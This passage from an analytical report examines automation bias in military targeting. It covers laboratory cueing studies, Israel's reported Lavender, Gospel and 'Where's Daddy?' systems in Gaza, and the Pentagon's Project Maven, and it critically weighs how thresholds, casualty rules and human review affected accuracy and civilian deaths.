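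The number of recommendations people overrule is therefore a poor measure of their control. If a headquarters reported that its analysts rejected one nomination in ten, the figure would be reassuring only if they rejected bad nominations much more often than good ones. The consequences of each error also matter. In targeting, choosing the wrong object can be far worse than finding nothing, whereas in a block-finding game it is no worse. A commander might therefore sensibly accept a lower overall score in return for fewer wrong strikes.

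The soldiers in the 2001 experiment did better than the students. According to Warden's summary, they accepted wrongly marked objects as targets 40% of the time. Military experience may partly explain the difference, but the students faced look-alikes chosen to fool them, and the students' cues were wrong less often. Warden and colleagues also describe a study in which soldiers received cues that were 85% reliable, through either an arrow in a headset or a hand-held display. The arrow helped more than the display when it was right and did more harm when it was wrong.

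In Warden's dissertation, people made many more errors when the cue was wrong than when it was right on all three kinds of display, with effect sizes of 1.10, 1.42 and 1.64. These figures overstate automation bias, because some of the extra errors come from losing the help of a correct cue. Comparing wrong-cue trials with uncued trials would isolate the harm better. People searched faster with two cues at once, such as an arrow and a map, than with one, but they made slightly more errors when the system was wrong (d = 0.15).

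### Marking everything

A cue can help people find a target without indicating which item it is. Li, Wolfe and Hulleman, in *Errors in Visual Search*, asked 20 students to find a letter T among Ls on a grainy background, and on half of the displays put a yellow square around each of the 24 letters. The squares gave no hint about which letter was the T, yet students missed fewer of the faintest Ts. Eye tracking showed that with the squares, students looked closer to each letter, including letters they would otherwise have passed over, which may explain the improvement. In an online version of the experiment the squares also slowed people down, but in this one they had no significant effect on speed.

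Li and colleagues had earlier shown each display twice to learn whether people's errors were random. If someone misses 20% of targets at random, the chance of missing the same target twice is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so a second look finds most of what the first one missed. If the person misses the same targets every time, the figure stays at 20% and a second look finds nothing new. With hard displays, people made both kinds of error, and the squares mainly reduced the repeatable ones. A tired analyst's lapses are probably closer to random, so a second look could catch many of them. It would help less with a target too faint to attract anyone's attention.

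Marking everything can't replace a ranking. It works with 24 letters, but 10,000 yellow squares would not help an analyst. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) describes a study in which people analysing military scenes did better with an aid that highlighted only the most relevant items, including weapons and gas canisters, than with one that highlighted every human and vehicle. Highlighting fewer items therefore helps if they are well chosen. The letter experiment suggests that marking everything could still supplement a ranking in a small, important area, such as the surroundings of a proposed target, where software could mark every building and vehicle and leave the analyst to decide what each one is.

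### Help that nobody noticed

Jei and colleagues tested a cueing method that might avoid distracting people from other things. Their system tracked the operator's eyes and gave no cue if the operator was already looking in the right place.

The participants were 25 students from officer training programmes and a veterans' association, 88% of them men, with an average age of 22. Each acted as a mission commander protecting a political convoy in hostile territory, with three simulated drones scouting ahead and a strike team on call. The commander sat in front of three 70-inch screens and a touchscreen table. When something important happened, such as the loss of a drone, the system waited three seconds. If the commander hadn't looked at the relevant part of the main screen by then, it showed a message, changed a colour or made a red box blink.

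Every student ran one mission with these cues and one without, in varying order. The researchers pulled them away twice per mission to do another task, as interruptions would in a real command centre. They scored each mission out of 100, with up to 50 points for the convoy's remaining health, 35 for speed and 15 for reporting late strikes.

Scores were significantly higher with the cues, but only among students who had the cues in their second mission. Those who had them in the first mission did about equally well in both, possibly because practice helped them in the second mission as much as the cues had in the first. Let C be the benefit of the cues and L the benefit of having already done one mission. Students who had the cues second scored C + L higher with them than without, and students who had them first scored C − L higher. If C − L is about zero, the cues were worth roughly as much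 as one practice mission.

That reading assumes the two benefits add together. The same pattern would appear if cues helped only people who already knew the task, which is close to the interpretation Jei and colleagues prefer. It would also appear if students who began with cues carried good habits into their second mission. The researchers want a further study with separate groups to settle the matter. They also point out that nobody has validated their score as a measure of human performance.

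The other measurements add little. With the cues, students were no faster at making their first decision after an interruption. They spent less time looking at the convoy's health bar, perhaps because the convoy was in less trouble. That was one of 16 comparisons of eye movements. Two of the 16 were significant, and about one would be expected by chance.

In interviews afterwards, 22 of the 25 students (88%) said they hadn't noticed the cues. The paper quotes three who found the messages helpful, and they may well be the only three who noticed. Jei and colleagues count it as a success that so few students noticed, because earlier attention-grabbing displays had annoyed people. They suggest that information can influence decisions without people being aware of it.

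"Not noticing" the cues may mean only that students didn't realise software had chosen when to show them. The researchers didn't tell students which mission had the cues, so a student could have read "UAV destroyed" and acted on it without knowing that the message was special. The paper doesn't report how often the cues appeared or whether students looked at them, although the eye tracker could have recorded where they looked.

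The difference matters for control. A commander who reads a message without knowing why it appeared can still weigh the information in it. If a blinking box does steer a commander's decision without their awareness, they can't weigh its influence, refuse it, allow for its faults, or tell an investigator about it later. The designers decided which changes counted as important, and a commander who didn't know of that decision would have no reason to look harder at the changes they left out.

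On the other hand, unnoticed help avoids one kind of automation bias. People who know that a system warns them about missed events may start to treat the absence of a warning as proof that nothing has happened, which they can't do if they don't know about the warnings. This advantage would probably disappear in service, since an army would have to tell its commanders what their equipment does. A log of each cue, what triggered it and what the commander did next would preserve most of the benefit and give reviewers something to examine.

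### A machine that disagrees

All these cues show people where to look. A recommendation also gives them a judgment, which may contradict one they have already made.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports a survey experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after seeing a suggestion. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were more prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. If short courses have the same effect, they could leave soldiers more trusting of AI than no training would. The survey can't establish that they do, because people who know more about AI also differ from others in many other ways.

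*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports two experiments in which participants judged whether people in a simulation were enemy combatants or civilians, heard a robot's opinion and decided whether to kill. The robot disagreed at random. When it did, participants reversed their decisions in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. Whether the robot was in the room or on a screen made no difference, although participants trusted the most humanlike version slightly more than the least humanlike one. Participants also felt more confident when the robot agreed with them, even though its agreement was random and carried no information.

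Changing one's mind is not always a mistake. Suppose that a person is right with probability p and a machine with probability m, that they err independently, and that there are only two possible answers. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the machine is

m(1 − p) / [m(1 − p) + p(1 − m)]

When the person and the machine disagree, the machine is more likely to be right than wrong if its accuracy, m, is greater than the person's, p. With p at 0.7 and m at 0.9, the machine is right in 79% of disagreements, and the person should usually defer to it. With m at 0.5, equivalent to random advice, the machine is right in 30%.

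A disagreement with the machine looks the same whether the machine is a good adviser or a poor one. To tell which it is, a person needs the machine's record, preferably on similar targets. Holbrook's participants behaved as if the machine were a good adviser. That might be a reasonable guess about a machine that someone has chosen to put in a weapon system, but it means people can trust the machine before they have evidence that it is reliable. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people treat an unproven system than of how they would treat one whose mistakes they had seen.

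The formula also assumes independent errors. A person and a machine given the same blurred picture may well make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The extra confidence participants gained from the robot's agreement would then be dangerous, because it might stop them from asking for another picture.

### From students to crews

Most of these participants were students or members of the public, and their decisions could not kill anyone. The few direct comparisons with soldiers don't suggest that military experience makes people immune to these effects. Yeh and colleagues found no difference between army personnel and civilians in how fast or how accurately they found mines, or in how much the arrows helped, but with eight people in each group, the study could have detected only a large difference. The army participants were better at remembering where targets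 had been.

Higher stakes might make people more careful. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people became warier of algorithms as decisions grew more important. But danger can also force people to decide quickly, as it did with the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, whereas a student who doubts an arrow can safely take another five seconds.

The error rates in these experiments were also far higher than many crews would see. Cues were wrong on 17% of trials in the student experiment, 25% in the military one and 40% in Conejo's. Patriot's fatal errors in Iraq were far rarer. Warden and colleagues cite research suggesting that people become more likely to follow a machine into an error as the machine becomes more reliable. In this respect, the problem is probably worse in the field than in the laboratory, because people stay more alert when they see two errors in 12 trials than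 when they see one in several months.

The sessions were also short. Crews who use a system for months may learn its typical errors, such as confusing water tankers with launchers, but only if somebody tells them whether earlier cues were correct. An analyst may never find out that a target they approved was wrong, whereas a student who picked the wrong block could be told within seconds.

Crews also work with colleagues, whereas most participants in these experiments worked alone. A second person helps if they bring separate information. The officer on the Vincennes who relayed reports that the aircraft was diving brought none. Similarly, two analysts who look at the same ranked list will both miss what it omits.

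The direction of these findings should carry over to trained crews better than the percentages do. Soldiers, like students, probably find marked targets faster and have trouble rejecting a plausible wrong cue. The tendency to miss unmarked targets is less certain and seems to depend on how surprising the targets are. Armies could measure all of this in their own units by planting a few false cues and unmarked targets in routine exercises over several months. They would need to count both the bad cues that crews accept and the good ones they reject, because a crew that ignored the system would accept no bad cues.

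## Israel's Lavender, Gospel and "Where's Daddy?" systems in Gaza

In most of the cueing experiments, people could tell whether the marked object was the right one if they looked closely enough. Membership of an armed group is much harder to check because it doesn't show in a photograph. On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in Israel and abducted 240. Israeli intelligence officers say the army afterwards used software to judge whether almost every person in the Gaza Strip belonged to an armed group.

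The officers described three systems. Lavender scores people by how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings to strike. "Where's Daddy?" alerts an officer when a listed person comes home.

Most of the public evidence comes from two investigations by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and its sister site Local Call. *A mass assassination factory* (November 2023) described the Gospel and drew on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024) described Lavender and "Where's Daddy?" and drew on six intelligence officers who had served in the war. The Guardian's report on Lavender, published the same day, isn't independent confirmation because +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the newspaper, according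 to Fortune (2024).

| | Lavender | The Gospel | "Where's Daddy?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it marks | People | Buildings and structures | A listed person's arrival at home |
| Inputs | Surveillance data on most residents, records of known operatives | Large amounts of intelligence data, not specified | Lists of names, tracking data |
| Score | 1 to 100 | None reported | None reported |
| Threshold | A minimum score, which officers moved | None reported for the software; officers applied a limit on expected civilian deaths | Entering the house |
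| Output | Names of potential targets, 37,000 at the peak | Recommended strikes | An automatic alert |
| Who describes it | Intelligence officers; a military lecture describes a similar machine | Intelligence officers and the military | Intelligence officers |

### A score for almost everyone

Lavender starts from records of known operatives, learns which characteristics they share, and looks for the same characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It then gives almost every person a rating from 1 to 100. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit, doesn't name Lavender but suggests what might raise a rating in such a machine. Its examples include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

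The best evidence that such a machine exists comes from the army. In 2023, before the war, "Colonel Yoav", the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University. Abraham obtained footage and slides from it. The colonel described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the final decisions. He said the army had first used it in May 2021, when the system identified commanders of Hamas missile squads.

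A high score means a person resembles the people in the training data, who may not all have been fighters. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants, and civil defence workers. A model trained on rescue workers' phone records will tend to give other rescue workers high scores. Other officers said Lavender sometimes flagged police, militants' relatives, people with the same name and nickname as a militant, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned.

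At first, officers used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and judged that Lavender had correctly linked 90% of them to Hamas. According to Abraham's sources, the army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

### Moving the threshold

In earlier wars, the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. There were a few dozen of these, so staff could research each one. After 7 October, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, and staff could not find enough names by hand. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that people "really shouted at us" to bring more targets. On days when too few people had a high enough score, he said, "we attacked at a lower threshold."

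Suppose that the threshold is 80 and a man scores 76. He isn't a target on Monday. On Tuesday the unit runs short of targets and lowers the threshold to 70, so he becomes one, although nobody has learned anything new about him. The following invented figures show what this can do to the list as a whole:

| Score | People | Actual operatives | Wrongly listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 |
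| 80–89 | 10,000 | 8,500 | 1,500 |
| 70–79 | 17,000 | 10,200 | 6,800 |

At a threshold of 80, the list has 20,000 names and 90% of them are right. Lowering the threshold to 70 adds 17,000 names, but about 40% of those are wrong, so accuracy across all 37,000 falls to 76%. An officer who remembers that the list was 90% accurate when tested, and who sees names without scores, would trust a man with a score of 76 as much as a man with a score of 96.

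The lower threshold also identifies 10,200 real operatives whom the higher one missed. That might justify the extra false alarms if the army then investigated the people flagged, but they are much harder to justify when it bombs those people and lowered the threshold because it was short of targets. B. said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the machine "started bringing us all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers".

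### How many names were wrong?

Four of the officers told Abraham that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people. If 10% of them were wrongly listed, that is 3,700 people.

If staff checked 300 names, sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval for the error rate of about 6.6% to 13.4%, or 2,400 to 5,000 people. The calculation also assumes that the sample's error rate applied to the list at its longest. B. said that 37,000 was the peak and that the number kept changing with the threshold. If staff took the sample from a shorter list with a higher threshold, the true number of errors would be higher, as in the invented example, where it is 8,800.

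Abraham writes that the staff checked the sample for "affiliation with Hamas". Hamas also governed Gaza, so they might have counted a policeman as a correct identification even if he wasn't a fighter. And if they relied on the same phone records as the software, they would have repeated some of its mistakes.

The size of the list is another reason to doubt the 90% figure. +972 Magazine gave Israel's estimate of Hamas's membership in Gaza as about 30,000. A list of 37,000 names that was 90% right would contain 33,300 real operatives. Lavender was also used to identify members of Islamic Jihad, so this is possible, but only if the software missed very few members of either group. It seems more likely that the list used a broad definition of an operative or contained more errors than the sample suggested.

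None of these figures is a death toll. The sources didn't say how many people on the list the air force attacked, and the 3,700 doesn't include relatives and neighbours who died in strikes on correctly listed people.

### What 20 seconds can establish

According to Abraham's sources, the only identity check officers made before approving a strike on a suspected junior operative was to confirm that the target was a man, which B. said was quick to tell from a voice. The army assumed that neither group had women in its military wing, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target and added "zero" value as a human. Estimating civilian deaths was a separate step, so the 20 seconds did not cover the whole approval.

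The check can catch women listed by mistake. If ten names in 100 are wrong and three of those belong to women, removing the three lowers the error rate from 10% to about 7%. But the check can't catch any man whom Lavender has wrongly listed. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened when an operative had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man, and all of these men would pass the check. Listening to a voice for twenty seconds also can't show why the man's score was high or whether he has anything to do with Hamas.

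A shortage of time doesn't fully explain why the check was so short. B. said he did dozens a day, and 60 checks of 20 seconds each take 20 minutes. Spending half an hour on each of the 37,000 names would have taken 18,500 hours, or about eight working days for 300 analysts. The army's Targets Administrative Division had hundreds of officers and soldiers, although they had other work and not all of them could have done this. Half an hour might have been enough to check whether a phone had changed hands, though it would not have matched the lengthy research the army used to do on senior commanders.

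Another officer gave a different reason, saying that for a junior militant, "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it". He accepted that this meant killing some people by mistake. By these accounts, the army had told the officers that they didn't need to check, so their behaviour differs from automation bias.

B. also defended the system, saying he had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism" than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is reasonable, because grieving and angry analysts also make mistakes. To test it, the army would have needed to compare Lavender's error rate with that of human analysts on the same names, and none of the sources mentioned such a comparison. The software also didn't remove emotion from the process, since people under the same pressure chose the threshold.

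### An alert that someone is home

"Where's Daddy?" and similar programs track thousands of listed people at once. When a listed person enters the family home, the software alerts a targeting officer, who marks the house for bombing. Abraham's sources said the army preferred to strike people at home because its surveillance systems could easily link everyone in Gaza to a house.

The officer learns from the alert only that a strike is now possible. It adds no evidence that the man is a militant or is about to attack anyone. He becomes urgent only because he might leave again and the army would lose its chance to kill him, whereas a fighter carrying a rocket to a launch site is urgent because of what he may do. An alert that went off when listed people approached weapons stores would have put the same names in a very different order.

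Striking targets when they are at home also increases the number of bystanders. An officer called A. gave the example of one Hamas operative in a house with ten civilians, usually women and children. He said that, as a result, most of the people killed were women and children.

Despite the urgency, strikes sometimes came hours after officers placed the target at home. In one case reported by +972 Magazine, officers understood that the target was home at 8 p.m., but the air force didn't bomb the house until 3 a.m., which left enough time to check again. The target had moved elsewhere with his family, and two other families with children were in the building. Three sources said they had witnessed a strike on a house that the target had already left.

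Errors about whether a target is still at home add to Lavender's errors in identifying operatives. If 90% of the listed people are operatives and 80% of them (an invented figure) are still at home when the bomb falls, 72% of strikes hit an operative.

Officers could also add names to the tracking systems. One source said he once added about 1,200 targets on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. "In retrospect, it seems like a serious decision I made," he said. As with the lower threshold, he was responding to a shortage of targets and had no new information about the people he added.

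### Buildings and a limit on expected deaths

The Gospel processes large amounts of data and recommends sites to bomb, including the homes of suspected operatives. The sources didn't describe a confidence score for the Gospel like Lavender's, but officers did decide which targets they could attack based on how many civilians they expected a strike to kill. One source said that under an order called "Collateral Damage 5", officers could act on every target file with an expected toll of five civilians or fewer.

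Raising this limit has the same effect as lowering Lavender's threshold. If the limit goes from 5 to 15, a house with an expected toll of 12 can now be attacked, although nothing about the house or the people in it has changed.

The expected toll was itself an estimate. According to +972 Magazine, software worked out how many people had lived in a house before the war and reduced the number by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had supposedly left. If ten people had lived in each of two houses and half of the neighbourhood had gone, the software would give five for each house. But one house may be empty and the other may still hold all ten, or 20 if relatives have taken shelter there. Under a limit of five, officers could bomb either. An estimate that is right on average for a neighbourhood can be badly wrong for a single house. One source recalled bombing a house without knowing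 that several families were hiding in it.

This part of the account has some support from beyond the anonymous officers. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* describes data the organisation found in May 2024, which the Israeli military had posted online, apparently by mistake. The data seemed to come from systems for monitoring evacuation and for projecting how many civilians an attack in a given area would harm. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four of the military's digital tools in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. The exposed data can't confirm the claims about Lavender's scores or the 20-second check.

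### What the Israeli military says

The military disputes much of this. Its replies below come from its statements to +972, a statement in The Washington Times (2024), and its reply to the Guardian, as quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024).

| | Intelligence officers | Israeli military |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | Software that scores people and marks them as targets | "Simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence; the army does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives |
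| The list | About 37,000 people marked for assassination | No such kill list exists |
| Human review | One check, of the target's sex, for junior operatives | An analyst must examine each target independently |
| Strikes on homes | The first option for listed people | No policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes |
| Civilian deaths | A fixed limit of up to 15 or 20 for each junior operative | An individual assessment for each target, and no strike if the expected harm is excessive |
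| The Gospel | Quantity over quality | Fast production of targets from accurate intelligence, with minimal harm to non-combatants |

Some of these replies are compatible with the officers' claims. A database can hold a score for each person. The army's rules could require an independent examination that units skipped in practice. Denying a policy to kill "tens of thousands" of people at home doesn't rule out a policy of bombing homes. Four days after the Lavender story appeared, a military spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, defended using the software to collect and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets, UPI reported.

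Other replies are harder to reconcile with the evidence. The claim that the army doesn't use AI to identify operatives conflicts with Colonel Yoav's lecture, although the lecture doesn't show how the army used the machine after October 2023. The reply about human review also directly conflicts with the accounts of the officers, who say the army itself dropped the independent check for junior targets.

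The military also says that Hamas uses civilians as human shields by placing fighters and weapons among them. All six of Abraham's sources agreed to some extent, citing tunnels under schools and hospitals. But several said the army routinely bombed suspected militants at home when no military activity was taking place there.

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that outsiders cannot fully judge these claims without access to the military's systems, but finds that the evidence suggests the military was more concerned with speed than with accuracy.

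### Software, rules or both?

The army changed its use of software and its rules on civilian deaths at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. Abraham told Democracy Now! that the systems, combined with an "extremely permissive" bombing policy, had led to the deaths of entire families. Just Security treats AI as one possible explanation for the high death toll, compatible with others. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman also considers the Gospel together with the looser rules on targets and casualties.

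The case for blaming the rules is strong. Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative, having previously allowed none. A general quoted by +972 Magazine said that in the American-led campaign against the Islamic State group, the limit when targeting a low-level commander was typically zero, and a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of US Central Command.

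Such a limit can matter more than errors in the list. Suppose the army carries out 100 strikes from a list that is 90% right, with a limit of 15 civilian deaths per strike. Up to 1,500 bystander deaths would be permitted. A perfect list would prevent ten of the strikes, saving ten wrongly listed men and at most 150 bystanders. Lowering the limit to five would reduce the permitted number of bystander deaths by 1,000. These figures are maximums, not estimates of how many people died. B. said that the limit did drop to five for a time, and that this made it "really difficult for us to attack" because the army couldn't bomb a house if the whole family was home.

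The case for blaming the software depends on the number of strikes. Figures in +972 Magazine allow a comparison with earlier operations:

| Operation in Gaza | Targets struck | Days | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266–6,231 | 51 | 103–122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| From October 2023 | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

Intelligence sources said that the air force ran out of worthwhile targets in 2014 and 2021, when it was striking 100 to 200 a day. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the army's new AI system produced 100 a day in 2021. Without such a system, the army would have struggled to find 15,000 targets in five weeks.

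However, the 2021 figures show that the software didn't raise the strike rate on its own. In 2021 the army already had its target machine but struck about as many targets per day as in earlier operations. At 100 targets a day, the machine would have supplied only 3,500 of the 15,000 targets in 2023. The rest must have come from faster software, an existing stock of targets or a broader definition of a target. The operations also had different aims, so the comparison can't show how much each factor contributed.

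The army also struck many targets for reasons that had little to do with scoring people. In the first five days, it classed 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed as "power targets", such as high-rises and public buildings. Sources who had worked on earlier such strikes said that they were meant to put pressure on civilians, and that a Hamas office on one floor served as an excuse. The air force's chief of staff said that every attack had a legitimate military target. *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels*, a 2025 investigation by +972 Magazine, describes strikes on vehicles leaving an attack site without specific intelligence about who was inside, on the assumption that a senior Hamas figure might be escaping. Permissive rules could evidently lead to deaths in such strikes without a ranked list.

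The officers also disagree about when the bombing of junior operatives took place. One, called E., said it happened on a large scale only in the first week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. The army reportedly approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists, without requiring a check of each name, only about two weeks into the war. If E. is right, much of the bombing came before that change, and the casualty rules deserve more of the blame. But another source said that a few weeks later, once ground troops had entered Gaza, the tracking systems came to include everyone Lavender had marked, which would mean the lists probably played a larger part.

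The software and the rules both seem to have mattered, and each made the other's effect worse. Software increased the number of possible strikes, and the rules increased the number of civilian deaths that officers could accept in each one. Even a list of 37,000 people would have led to few strikes on family homes if the limit on civilian deaths per strike had stayed at zero, and a limit of 15 would have put far fewer families at risk with a list of only a few dozen commanders. But the decision to target every operative came first, and by Abraham's account the army turned to automation because of it.

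Better evidence would require a record of who died in each strike. In previous wars, Israeli intelligence checked after a strike whether it had killed the target and how many civilians had died, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. Sources told +972 Magazine that the army stopped doing this for junior operatives marked by AI, to save time. The army therefore had no routine way to check whether the 90% figure from its early sample still held.

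## Maven: from boxes on drone video to ranked target lists

Project Maven began in April 2017 as a Pentagon effort to use artificial intelligence to find objects in drone video. It grew into the Maven Smart System, a map-based program that American forces use to find targets, choose weapons and order strikes. Lavender's users described it only anonymously, but several of Maven's builders have talked on the record, chiefly to Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, whose book *Project Maven* came out in 2026. In an extract from the book, *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, Manson writes that she spent almost a year trying to persuade Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project until late 2021, to speak to her.

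*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the book, praises its neutrality but raises the possibility that its author sometimes got a curated view. Most later accounts of Maven draw on her reporting, so when several give the same figure, they often share one source.

### A dot that an officer could click

American drones were filming far more than anyone could watch. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes five people who stared at drone video all day and still missed a lot. To show what software could do, a colleague of Cukor's paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. The demonstration impressed Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, who approved the project.

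Cukor wanted to go beyond dots on video to a "Google Earth for war", a digital map on which an officer could click a white dot, take its coordinates and target it. Attaching coordinates turns a dot from a suggestion of where to look into something close to a target nomination. Officials said publicly that Maven had nothing to do with targeting, but Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that her reporting traces the targeting aim quite robustly.

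Google supplied some of the first algorithms. In 2018 more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter of protest, according to Pigman's *AI at war* (2026), and the company let its contract run out. Its algorithms remained in use in Afghanistan until 2019, and then under another firm until Apple bought that firm. Cukor turned to Palantir for the map. Pigman dates Palantir's arrival to 2024, which looks like a mistake. Kraus describes the company working on a prototype in 2018, and *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), dates its arrival to soon after Google left.

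The army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the map for targeting in 2020 and used it to help Ukraine in 2022. By May 2025 the system reportedly had more than 20,000 users. Palantir claims that the number doubles every six months, and CSIS infers from this claim that the system has about 80,000 users in 2026. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make the system a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget.

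### Flickering boxes

According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), Maven's first algorithms reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by American special forces, in December 2017. Manson told Hendrix that the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would upset few people.

The algorithms failed at first. They assessed each frame of video separately, so the mark on an object kept appearing and disappearing. If a model recognises a truck in 60% of frames and the video runs at 30 frames a second, the mark is missing from 12 frames every second. The software also marked everything it could recognise, whether or not it mattered. Analysts found the marks distracting and soon stopped using the software.

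The flicker probably drew attention to the wrong things. Flashing is very noticeable, and the marks that flashed would have been those on doubtful detections, while objects that the model recognised in every frame would have had steady marks.

The project then sent someone who understood drone analysis to work beside the analysts and adjust the software. One question was whether to mark a person with a box or a blob, because a blob can cover what is on the person's shoulder, which may be the only sign of whether they are armed. During a live raid, an algorithm finally spotted someone hiding in the bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. This won over some sceptics, though Kraus reports that more than half of Maven's detections at the time were wrong.

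A detector that is wrong that often can still be useful. Special forces on a raid might gladly check two empty bushes if the detector also warned them of a gunman in a third. The same error rate would be intolerable if each detection led to a strike.

Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of Shabibi's investigation, gives a lower figure from Manson's book. The first models were less than 30% accurate at detection in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. These figures may not apply to Somalia, since Maven had trained its models on thousands of hours of video from there.

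The meaning of "detection accuracy" also depends on what is counted. It could be the share of flags that were right, the share of real objects that the model found, or the share of frames in which it found them. If a model recognises a man in 30% of frames, and each frame is independent of the others, it has a 97% chance of marking him at least once in ten frames. In practice the frames aren't independent, because a man under a tree is hard to see in all of them.

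None of these figures includes a comparison with people watching the same video, so we can't tell from them whether the early models were better or worse than analysts. The figures are also old. In Ukraine in 2022, the models again did badly at first because nobody had adapted them to snow or tanks. Bateman and Manson describe how the Americans had the models retrained overnight on pictures of the tanks heading for Kyiv. CSIS writes that the system has improved dramatically since 2024, but gives no error rate.

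### From video feed to strike

Suppose that a drone films a truck leaving a depot. The truck passes through these steps in the Maven Smart System:

| Step | What the software selects or orders | Criterion, where CSIS gives one | What the user can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data feeds | Places data from many sources on one map | None | Each kind of sensor data in turn |
| Computer vision | Chooses which objects get a yellow box | None | The picture inside the box |
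| Human validation | Presents labels for a person to review | None for their order | The picture and the label |
| Target workflow | Opens a file on the detection that the user selects | The user's choice | Other data about the place |
| Choice of weapon | Proposes and ranks aircraft and other weapons | Factors such as time to strike, distance and fuel | The figures for each option |
| Language model | Finds patterns in detections and suggests actions | None | The text it writes |

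In 2024 US Central Command's copy of the system drew on 179 data sources, including drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown significantly since. An analyst who sees the truck on video can check whether an intercepted call points to the same depot. This cross-check is useful as long as the two sources don't share an error, as neighbouring Patriot radars may have done in 2003.

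The system presumably draws a yellow box only when its confidence passes a threshold, so the person who validates the label would see only the trucks that passed. That person can judge from the picture whether the object is a truck, but the picture may not show who is driving it or why.

Once the user selects the truck as a target, the program turns it into a task. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. This wasted time, and copying coordinates by hand must have introduced errors, but each transfer also put the detection in front of another person, who may have caught some of them.

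CSIS gives criteria only for the ranking of weapons. It doesn't explain why an analyst sees some of the several thousand yellow boxes before others, although that order determines which truck gets attention at all. The weapon criteria it names concern speed and logistics. The map can also show where civilians are, so a commander may take them into account. But if the list puts the fastest weapon first, a jet with a large bomb eight minutes away will appear above a drone with a small missile 15 minutes away, even if the truck is passing through a village.

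Language models came later. In November 2024, Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's model Claude to classified networks. Bateman and Manson say that language models speed up the steps that lead to a decision, while other parts of Maven find targets in pictures. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the NGA, told Manson that language models can process thousands of detections, find patterns over time and help analysts work out what an enemy intends.

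Such patterns are harder to check than a box. If a model writes that six trucks are resupplying a missile unit, the claim depends on six labels and on an inference about what the trucks are doing. If each label has a 90% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, there is a 53% chance that all six are right, and the sentence would read just as fluently if some were wrong.

The model may also change while the screen looks the same. In 2026 the Pentagon told its suppliers to remove Claude after Anthropic insisted on limits to its use in mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A replacement could find different patterns in the same detections, and users would have to learn what kinds of mistakes it makes.

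Manson told Hendrix that people took part at six points in the military's decision process. With Maven, computers were replacing people at three of them, and people were becoming supervisors at one. The commander still made the final decision to strike. This comes from her reporting in 2023 and 2024, before the wider use of language models.

### What the daily figures count

Claims about Maven's speed mix what the system could handle with what people did with it:

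| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 70 on some days, 267 on the busiest | Points that the 18th Airborne Corps passed to Ukraine with Maven's help |
| About 1,000 a day | Targets the system could process before it had language models |
| 5,000 a day | Targets it could process with them |
| More than 1,000 in 24 hours | Targets that American forces struck at the start of the 2026 war with Iran |

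According to Kraus, the Americans called what they sent the Ukrainians "points of interest" to avoid implying that they were fighting Russia. Each point often included an elevation, a time and a slightly imprecise location. The points were in effect target nominations, and the Ukrainians decided which to attack.

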